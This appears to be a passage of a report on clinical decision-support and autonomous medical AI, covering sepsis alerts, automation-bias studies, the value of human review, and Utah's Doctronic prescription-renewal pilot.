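The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, got a much better response. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports 31,591 alerts from 469,419 patient visits at five hospitals. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, and for 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. The system's sensitivity was 82%.

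At one hospital, TREWS alerted only after a sign of organ dysfunction, as clinicians had requested. Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms, as it does in implanted defibrillators, but it also shortens the warning time.

By contrast, staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026). The share of sepsis cases in which an alert gets a person's attention is roughly

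sensitivity × share of alerts that staff answer in time

For TREWS, that is 82% × 73%, or about 60%. For Epic's original model, it is 33% × 13%, or about 4%. These figures come from different hospitals, and they hold only if staff answer true and false alerts equally often. Some clinicians who didn't acknowledge an alert may already have been treating the patient.

TREWS may also have saved lives. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes a study of 590,736 patients at five hospitals, 6,877 of whom had sepsis that TREWS flagged before they received antibiotics. Prompt confirmation of the alert was associated with lower mortality.

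However, the study did not randomly assign patients to prompt or late confirmation. Clinicians probably confirm typical cases faster than confusing ones, which are harder to treat. A short-staffed ward may answer alerts late and also give worse care. A patient who dies before anyone responds to the alert counts as a late confirmation. If clinicians hurry to the sickest patients, that could also make prompt confirmation look less helpful than it is. Statistical adjustment can correct only for differences that the hospital recorded. TREWS had flagged every patient in this comparison, so the comparison can't show how they would have done without the system.

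### Trials of sepsis alerts

Randomized studies avoid most of these problems, but they are smaller. The same 2026 review describes one of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, in which a flag in the record also notified a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care. In a Thai trial, alerts raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%, though the median time fell by only four minutes.

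Sepsis monitoring reduced deaths in one study but had no material effect on the measured outcomes in another, according to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026).

Larger analyses, on balance, suggest a benefit. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts, though part of that may reflect general improvements in care. *Digital innovation in healthcare* (2025) used records from 718,000 patients in England's National Health Service and found that the odds of death fell in all three hospital groups after each introduced its screening tool. After adjustment for existing trends, the fall was significant in only two of them.

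Sepsis alerts can therefore help, at least where staff respond to them. Faster antibiotics are better established than fewer deaths.

### Reducing the burden

**Higher thresholds** miss more cases. They also need local testing, because if the goal is to catch 60% of cases, a threshold score of 25 would be too high at Michigan and lower than necessary at Emory.

Muting or bundling repeated alerts reduces interruptions but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate. Wong and colleagues simulated silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one. This greatly reduced the total, but most of the remaining alerts were still false. Tuttle and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, hardly better than chance. Patients who later developed sepsis often set off a false alert early, which then silenced the alert they needed. A safer rule would allow a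 new alert during the mute if the score rose markedly.

**Removing low-value alerts** addresses distrust directly. Ancker and colleagues cite a before-and-after comparison at a children's hospital that retired irrelevant drug warnings. Pharmacists still overrode 86% of warnings afterward, down from 93%. For bedside monitors, *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* (2022) reviewed 69 publications and concluded that software can relieve alarm fatigue. Most of those publications tried to eliminate technically false alarms, which leaves the accurate but useless ones.

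Tiered alerts interrupt only for the most serious warnings and show the rest quietly. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) found that tiers, required explanations for overrides and software that learns which alerts to suppress had all proved feasible, but only in single-site studies. Those studies are weak evidence that any of these measures prevents harm.

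Sending the alert to someone with time to act has better support, because the randomized study with the pharmacist tested it. But the study combined the pharmacist's notification with a flag for the other staff, so it can't show how much each contributed.

### When an alert is safer than an action

Letting Epic's sepsis model order antibiotics by itself would be a mistake. At the 60% threshold, 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis, and needless antibiotics cause side effects and encourage resistant bacteria. Clinicians usually have a few hours to check, and at the bedside they can learn things that are not in the record.

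The comparison changes if nobody answers. Let a be the probability that a person responds correctly and in time. Ignoring the harm of a short delay, the expected harm of alerting is

p × (1 − a) × M + R

while acting at once costs (1 − p) × F, as before. Suppose a case has a 20% chance of needing action, a missed action does 10 units of harm, a wrong one does 1, and a check costs 0.1. Acting has an expected harm of 0.8. Alerting costs 0.3 if staff answer 90% of the alerts that matter, but 1.5 if they answer only 30%. Alerting is safer only if they answer more than 65%.

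A hospital can measure a as the share of true alerts that staff respond to in time to help. If a is low, requiring a person to handle every case keeps the machine from acting on false alerts, but staff miss many of the true ones. The rule may also shift blame to the staff. The paper that cites the FDA's data on alarm-related deaths calls alarm fatigue "a human error", although nurses don't choose to receive hundreds of alarms a day.

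Hospitals can also automate a step that does little harm if it is wrong. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarizes a study of software that automatically calls a hospital's rapid response team. The team still decides on treatment, but the call no longer depends on a busy ward noticing an alert. The automatic calls were associated with fewer deaths and more team activations. This does not prove that the software prevented deaths, and if too many calls are false, the team may start to distrust them too.

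## Automation bias: how often a reviewer catches the machine's mistake

People who receive too many false alerts start to ignore them, but when a machine is usually right, people tend to accept its errors. Requiring prior approval then delays every action but stops few of the wrong ones, so its value depends largely on how many errors the reviewer catches.

### Bias, complacency and justified reliance

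*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the standard definition of automation bias: the use of automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A person with this bias accepts the machine's answer instead of checking it.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it, as when a pharmacist approves a renewal at the wrong dose because the software proposed it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a pharmacist overlooks a dangerous drug combination because no warning appeared.

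Complacency, the reduced checking that the FDA warns about in closed-loop devices, often leads to automation bias, but either can occur without the other. A nurse who has stopped checking a monitor makes no error while the monitor is right, and a careful nurse may read evidence that the monitor is wrong and still follow it.

Relying on a good tool is a bias only when the person had better evidence within reach, or had already found the right answer and gave it up. Someone with no other information should follow a program that is right 97% of the time, even though they will be wrong in the other 3% of cases.

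### The flight simulation

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students steered with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when a reading called for it. Half had the monitoring aid, which was right on 88 of 100 events, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always correct.

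| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid got right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.9 | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with an automated aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. They underestimated the aid rather than trusting it blindly. On average they thought it was about 82% reliable, when it was 94% reliable at both announcing events and giving instructions.

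The aid still improved performance overall, because it helped on many events and hurt on few. If people kept responding the same way, it would be a net benefit as long as it was wrong on fewer than about one event in five.

### Clinicians and wrong advice

A 2012 review of health research by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt found that clinicians dropped correct decisions in favour of wrong automated advice 6% to 11% of the time, according to PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a similar rate among medical experts who judged tissue samples with AI support. In 560 assessments, wrong advice overturned 38 correct judgments (7%), and right advice corrected 29 wrong ones. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the experts' estimates less accurate.

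The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right. To judge how useful a reviewer is, an organization needs to know what share of the machine's errors the reviewer catches.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured how often 27 radiologists rated mammograms correctly when an AI's suggestion was right and when it was wrong. Each radiologist rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, after seeing a suggested rating for each that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When they were wrong, the share fell to 20% for the least experienced, 25% for the middle group and 46% for the most experienced.

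*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, warns against applying these figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and wrong unusually often. The radiologists also all had the AI's suggestions, so the results don't show how many of the 12 they would have got right alone.

Errors of omission occur in mammography too. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed they also spent less time looking at those cases.

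Reviewers can miss an error simply because the case is hard. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) separates this from bias by comparing clinicians with and without AI on cases that the AI got wrong. They diagnosed 63% of these cases correctly on their own and 53% with the AI's advice. Bias explains the ten-point difference, but the clinicians missed 37% even without advice. If people and machines find the same cases difficult, reviewers are least reliable on the cases where the machine is most likely to be wrong.

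### Flawed advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan. Forty-four physicians, each with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations offered to half of the physicians. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the group offered error-free advice scored 84.9%. The difference was 14 points after adjustment.

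If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, the difference on those cases was about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants read the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, so the difference might have been larger if everyone had. The comparison group received good advice rather than no advice, so the trial does not show that flawed advice left physicians worse off than working alone.

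In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians first answered 16 dermatology questions each. They then saw the answers of a program called CORA, with the passages it cited, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

When a physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases (65%). When the physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched in 110 of 171 cases (64%). A reviewer with perfect judgment would score 100% on both measures, and one who always deferred to CORA would score 0% on the first and 100% on the second. Chanda and colleagues therefore describe the physicians as discriminating but poorly calibrated.

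CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians corrected 31 of its 92 errors but gave a wrong final answer in 67 cases that it had got right. Accepting every answer from CORA would have produced 36 more correct decisions than the physicians made after reviewing them.

| Reviewers | Correct when the machine was wrong |
|---|---|
| Radiologists, from least to most experienced (Dratsch and colleagues) | 20%, 25%, 46% |
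| Physicians answering dermatology questions (Chanda and colleagues) | 34% |
| Students given wrong flight instructions (Skitka) | 35% |
| Clinicians making diagnoses (*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*) | 53% |

Reviewers sometimes catch most of the machine's mistakes. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in only a quarter of cases, though 10% of cases led to unnecessary treatment.

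Reviewers at work may catch a smaller share of errors than people in experiments, because they see errors less often. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, note that more accurate automation strengthens the bias. But reviewers at work may also know the patient, and their mistakes have real consequences, which could help them catch more.

### What a review is worth

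Suppose a program renews prescriptions and 3% of its renewals are wrong. A wrong one does 100 units of harm, a review takes 1 unit of a pharmacist's time, and the delay costs patients 0.5 units on average. Without review, the expected cost is 0.03 × 100 = 3 units per renewal. If the pharmacist catches a share c of the wrong renewals, the cost with review is

1 + 0.5 + 3 × (1 − c)

A pharmacist who catches every error reduces the cost to 1.5 units. One who catches half of the errors leaves it at 3, the same as with no review, and one who catches a third raises it to 3.5.

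Reviewers also refuse some correct renewals, and a patient may then go without medicine. In the cost rule, this adds p × w × M, where p is the share of renewals that are correct (97%), w is the share of those that the reviewer refuses, and M is the harm of a refusal. M is 20 units in the next table.

| Correct renewals refused | Share of errors the reviewer must catch for review to pay |
|---|---|
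| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 63% |
| 5% | 82% |
| 8% | Review never pays |

The physicians in the dermatology study caught 34% of CORA's errors and ended up wrong on 10% of the cases CORA had got right. At those rates, reviewing a renewal would cost about 5.5 units, or about 4 if the review itself were free and instant. A pharmacist with the patient's file might do far better than a physician answering exam questions, so an organization should measure both rates among its own reviewers.

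Even a weak reviewer can be worth having where errors are common. If 20% of the renewals in a group picked out by a confidence score are wrong, acting without review costs an average of 20 units per renewal. Ignoring wrongful refusals, a reviewer needs to catch only 7.5% of the errors to justify the 1.5 units each review costs.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A reviewer's catch rate may also fall over time if the machine does most of the work. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a decline at four Polish centres that began using software in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The software was on only some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after its introduction.

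Before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). Chance is unlikely to explain a fall of that size, but several other things might:

- The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 over similar three-month periods, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that busier or more tired doctors may have found less.
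- The later patients were slightly younger, and adenomas are much less common in younger people. The fall persisted after statistical adjustment, which can correct only for recorded differences.
- The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, and doctors found six cancers before and eight after.
- The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Osmani doubts that they could have lost a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

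Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, call the change "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors who can rely on the software to spot growths may put less effort into spotting them and more into other parts of the examination. In a reply printed with the letter, the Polish team describe their study as hypothesis-generating, not definitive. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another colonoscopy study, describes reassuring signs that doctors learn from the software.

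The Polish results are therefore weak evidence of lost skill. But a change of habit would cause the same problem as lost skill for an organization that relies on people to notice when the machine is wrong or switched off. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate audits of how doctors perform with and without it.

### Testing the remedies

Telling reviewers to be careful has little effect. In a second experiment, Skitka gave the flight task to 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Adding a second person did not reduce errors, nor did displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction or telling students that they must check. Explaining the two kinds of error helped somewhat, as students then followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

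*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which **deciding before seeing the machine's answer** reduced over-reliance. But the physicians in the dermatology study all decided first, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether it matters if clinicians see the AI's analysis before or after giving their own. Among 70 clinicians, those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that chance could explain. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI was usually right, which favours seeing its answer early, and the researchers did not plant errors.

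In the trial, clinicians who went first typed their own analysis into the system before it answered. In a sample of these cases, the AI's answer included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. Such agreement is not independent confirmation, so the program should produce its answer without access to the reviewer's.

Explanations can make the problem worse. When physicians in the dermatology study thought none of the cited passages supported a wrong answer from CORA, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought a passage did support it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. But *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomized study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI lowered accuracy by 11.3 points and image-based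 explanations gave no significant protection. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* also found that showing physicians the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of biased answers.

According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations help when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. A link to the laboratory result behind a proposed dose makes checking easier, but a fluent paragraph defending the dose does not.

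In the selective-prediction study, withholding the AI's uncertain answers restored clinicians' accuracy to 62% on the cases the AI got wrong, almost the same as when they worked alone, but it also increased false negatives.

Seeded errors are known mistakes that an organization mixes into the reviewer's queue and removes before they take effect. They are most useful for measuring what share of errors a reviewer catches. About 30 of 1,000 real renewals are wrong, but nobody knows which, so the catch rate can't be calculated from them. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is somewhere between about 46% and 72%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or the result will be misleading. It is doubtful that they also keep reviewers alert, since Lyell and colleagues report that exposing people to automation failures had little success as a remedy for automation bias.

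Asking reviewers how much the machine influenced them cannot replace measuring how often they catch its mistakes. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 65 of 185 medical students became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same, so they noticed its influence but could not reliably tell whether it had helped.

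Independent information raises the limit on what a reviewer can catch:

c = share of errors visible to the reviewer × share of visible errors noticed

If 40% of wrong renewals result from facts missing from the patient's record, a pharmacist who sees only that record can catch at most 60% of them, and one who notices 80% of the visible errors catches 48% overall. Phoning the patient would reveal some of the rest, but each review would take longer. Reviewers can also overlook information they have, as Skitka's students did when they ignored accurate gauges on their screens.

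### Reasons to keep a weak reviewer

A review that fails the cost test may still prevent rare disasters. Suppose one renewal in 10,000 contains a gross error, such as a tenfold overdose, that does 50,000 units of harm. These errors add 5 units to the average harm per renewal. A pharmacist who misses most ordinary mistakes but catches 90% of the gross ones prevents 4.5 of those units, three times the cost of the review. But a fixed dose limit might catch the same errors at lower cost and without the lapses that fatigue causes in human reviewers.

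Accountability is another reason, because a named person who must answer for a decision may take more care over it. The evidence for this is mixed. *Check the box!* cites flight simulations in which responsibility for performance or accuracy reduced automation bias. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

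Human review can also make a decision easier to contest, since the person affected can ask somebody to explain and change it. That requires a reviewer with the power to reverse the decision, which Michigan's phone staff did not have. An organization can provide such a reviewer either before or after the action.

The objection to keeping weak review is that a nominal reviewer hides who is responsible. When a pharmacist approves a wrong prescription renewal, the record shows a human error, even if the employer allowed ten seconds per case and the software left out the fact that mattered. The employer and the software's maker then have less reason to fix the cause. The reviewer also has a reason to agree with the machine. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, points out that an expert who wrongly overrules an AI has to defend that choice, so agreeing may feel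 safer.

The objection is strongest where the organization has never measured the catch rate. An employer that knows its pharmacists catch a third of the errors can still use them to catch glaring ones, but it cannot fairly blame them for the two-thirds they miss. For ordinary errors, it would do better to make a named manager accountable for the program's error rate and have the pharmacists review the riskiest renewals and a random sample of the rest.

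## Diagnosis and prescribing without a clinician's sign-off

Regulators have let a few programs make medical decisions that no clinician checks first. They have usually done so only for narrow tasks and after tests against human judgment, but those tests vary widely in quality.

### Referral for diabetic eye disease

In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, the first program it allowed to make a screening decision without a specialist reading the images. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, often without symptoms until the patient's sight is at risk. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, checks photographs of both retinas, taken in a primary-care clinic, for this damage. It can return an instruction to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to test again in 12 months. It does not diagnose other eye diseases or choose a treatment.

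*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinal disease at ten US clinics. Clinic staff with no experience of retinal photography took the pictures the program used, after a short training course. A specialist reading centre judged each patient's eyes from wider photographs and a scan of the retina's layers, so the program had to match experts who had better information than it did.

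Among the 819 patients with a usable result, the program missed 25 of the 198 who had more than mild disease and referred 65 of the 621 who did not. After correction for the extra high-risk patients in the trial, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%, above the researchers' preset goals of 85% and 82.5%.

The program also checks whether the photographs are good enough to judge. If they are not, it prompts the operator to retake them, and a patient whose eyes it still can't assess goes to a specialist. It gave a result for 96% of the patients whom the reading centre could assess.

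A needless referral means an extra appointment for the patient. A missed case is more serious, but the disease usually progresses over years, and the program may still detect it if the patient returns after 12 months. Many people with diabetes also skip their yearly eye examination, so without the program they would not be tested.

The maker carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for the program's diagnostic errors when a clinic uses it as intended. The American Medical Association adopted the same principle for autonomous medical AI in 2019. Holding a family doctor responsible for a retinal diagnosis would do little to prevent mistakes, because the doctor can't check it, while the company can improve the program.

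### Clearing a normal chest X-ray

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report some chest X-rays without a radiologist. It issues a final report only when it classifies an image as normal with high confidence, and radiologists report the rest. Oxipit introduces it in stages, first on a hospital's old images, then with radiologists checking its reports, and finally without review.

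A "normal" report has consequences because it can end the search for disease. If a small tumour is causing a patient's cough and the program misses it, no radiologist will see it, and the patient's doctor may stop investigating. The wrong action for this program is a false all-clear, so the share of "normal" reports that are correct is the figure that matters to a patient.

In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Plesner, Müller and colleagues ran ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. It flagged 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal images, including 616 of the 617 with critical findings. Radiologists had identified 72% of the abnormal images and 93.5% of the critical ones in their original reports. ChestLink cleared only 120 of the 429 normal images, which limited how much work it could save.

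Even so, ten of ChestLink's 130 all-clears (8%) were wrong, because nearly three-quarters of these patients had abnormal X-rays. At a clinic where only 10% of X-rays are abnormal, the same sensitivity and specificity would make about 0.4% of the all-clears wrong. ChestLink would also clear about 25% of all X-rays there, compared with 9% in the Danish hospitals. The case for letting it report alone is therefore much stronger in primary care, where fewer X-rays are abnormal, than in hospitals like these.

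A second Danish study, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), tested another company's software on 1,961 patients. The software could clear between a quarter and a half of the unremarkable images while flagging at least 98% of the remaining images. But its misses were, on average, more serious than the radiologists', so comparing miss rates alone would have made the software look better than it was. Both studies used old images, and neither followed patients whose X-rays only a machine had read.

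### Utah's prescription renewals

A prescription renewal directly changes what a patient takes. In January 2026 Utah let Doctronic test an AI system that renews prescriptions, at first with a doctor's approval and later without it. The state used its "regulatory sandbox", which suspends particular rules while a company tries out a product.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure. Despite the word "draft", the parties signed it in October 2025. A renewal goes through four steps:

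1. The patient proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system compares the photograph with Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed medicines. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor.
3. It asks the patient about the condition, the drug's effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any laboratory tests that are due.
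4. It approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days, or refers the request to a doctor.

The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it to a doctor. According to Medical Economics (2026), a renewal costs $4, and patients can have a free video visit if the system does not clear their request.

The system may renew about 190 common medicines, including drugs for blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, but it may not start a drug or change a dose. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists the exclusions as controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

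### From approval to sampling

Utah plans to withdraw human review in three phases. The signed agreement counts patients:

| Phase | Patients | What Doctronic's doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the system has issued it |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In practice, the state seems to count renewals separately for each drug class. Deseret News (2026) reported in April that Doctronic had to complete at least 250 prescriptions in each of nine drug classes to leave phase one. The agreement also lists nine classes, and it allows the state to change the plan in writing. Counting by class raises the minimum for phase one from 250 patients to 2,250 renewals. If phase two works the same way, it covers another 9,000 renewals.

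Counting by drug class is safer, because 250 renewals of blood-pressure tablets are almost no evidence of how well the system handles blood thinners. But under either version, the agreement lists performance measures, such as the share of cases in which doctors agree with the AI, without setting a minimum score.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires doctors to review every case.

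Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one seven months after it began. In July, Perrone (2026) also reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that doctors were reviewing every order and that the company expected to move to full automation soon. On that evidence, the system has so far worked under prior approval, although the pilot is often described as autonomous.

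### What the results measure

In May the state published results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. For every 1,000 requests, the published percentages work out roughly as follows:

| The system's decision | The doctors' judgment | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, second agreed with the system | 43 |
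| Renew | Neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| Refer | Doctor thought the referral appropriate | 193 |
| Refer | Doctor thought it too cautious | 87 |

The first doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of the two doctors agreed with 97%. The second figure is higher partly because Doctronic had the second doctor review only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the system, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

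Doctronic's own doctors made these judgments. They also judged whether a renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered. If a patient didn't mention a recent hospital stay, neither the AI nor the doctor would know about it, and their shared mistake would count as agreement. The eye-disease trial avoided this problem by giving the experts better images than the AI had.

Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that the state had earlier cited an even higher figure, from Doctronic's data, which showed the system matching human doctors more than 99% of the time. This figure probably comes from a company study of 500 urgent-care video visits, which the agreement describes. The system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of those visits, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. Treating urgent-care patients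 is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for months.

In October, the radio station KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project published later figures that Doctronic had reported to the state. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarizes them. Patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both doctors disagreed with the AI because of safety concerns.

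Fewer than 600 out of 2,317 is at most 26%, far below the 72% in the May results. The two percentages are probably based on different groups. The 2,317 may include people who gave up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that wasn't on the list, while the 72% may cover only requests that the system fully assessed.

The number of reviewed renewals is also unclear, which makes the 13 safety disagreements hard to interpret. The rate is about 2% if doctors reviewed about 600 renewals, or about 0.8% if they reviewed 72% of all requests. Either rate would matter in a service with tens of thousands of patients, which the founders expected in the first year (Fortune, 2026). However, a disagreement does not mean that a patient was injured. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot,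 reports that the state's analysis of earlier disagreements put the risk to patients between none and "minor-to-moderate".

Doctronic also reports no adverse events. As long as doctors approve each renewal first, that result reflects the safety of the AI and the doctors together, so it can't show what would have happened if the 13 disputed renewals had gone straight to a pharmacy.

Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's figures for the state. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is encouraging, but two doctors working from the same incomplete record can make the same mistake.

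### What the system cannot see

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on April 20 to suspend the pilot. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the service was running. They argued that a doctor must reassess the patient at every refill, and that people who renew without this may stay on an outdated or poorly chosen treatment for months or years. Alan Smith, the board's chair, gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

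The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a doctor was still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. This was a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, but it did not address the objection to phases two and three.

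The American College of Physicians (2026) focused on those later phases, writing in June that agreement between the AI and its reviewers does not establish that the system is safe to use alone. It wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence from varied groups of patients, including evidence on whether the system misses important problems or wrongly refuses renewals. It also warned of automation bias, which would inflate the agreement rate if reviewing doctors deferred to the AI.

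Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues made the most specific criticism in *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription*, published in JAMA Internal Medicine in August. They found nothing in the public documents showing that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. As Nonalgorithmic quotes them, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." A rule that sends patients with failing kidneys to a doctor doesn't help if the system has no kidney test results and the patient feels well.

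The state's memorandum largely concedes that the data are limited. It describes Surescripts as a "fill record" that lacks the test results, blood pressure readings and notes in a full medical record. It also accepts that the missing information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats. But it argues that many ordinary renewals are no better informed. Doctors covering for a colleague often approve requests from a queue with little individual review, and telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen. In Utah, a pharmacist may give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval.

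These comparisons show that a full record is not the normal standard, but they don't establish that the normal standard is safe. A pharmacist's emergency refill also differs from a service that patients can use repeatedly. According to the memorandum itself, a pharmacist may know the patient and talks to them face to face.

The state's other defence is that the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which a full record matters most. The list does not fully support this, because it includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, and sacubitril-valsartan, a heart-failure drug. Nonalgorithmic points out that both need blood tests for safe use. Metformin, a diabetes drug, is also on the list, although the memorandum cites it as a drug for which kidney function is relevant.

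The state tightened the rules. Its memorandum proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug. It also proposed asking patients on certain blood thinners about bleeding, recent painkiller use and planned surgery before each refill. If a patient answered "yes" to any question, the case would go to a doctor. These patients would also get only a 30-day supply at first, see a doctor after about 90 days and need current laboratory results on file. For chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug that can disturb the body's salts, the state proposed a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

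For other medicines, the memorandum rejected a strict requirement that the system obtain the patient's medical record. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, and note the reason if they decline both. A strict requirement would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to reach, since an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary-care provider.

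### Access, cost and caution

Going without a drug can be as dangerous as taking the wrong one. A patient who runs out of a blood thinner may have a stroke while waiting for an appointment. The state's memorandum cites an estimate that not taking medicines as prescribed is associated with 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and costs $100 billion to $300 billion.

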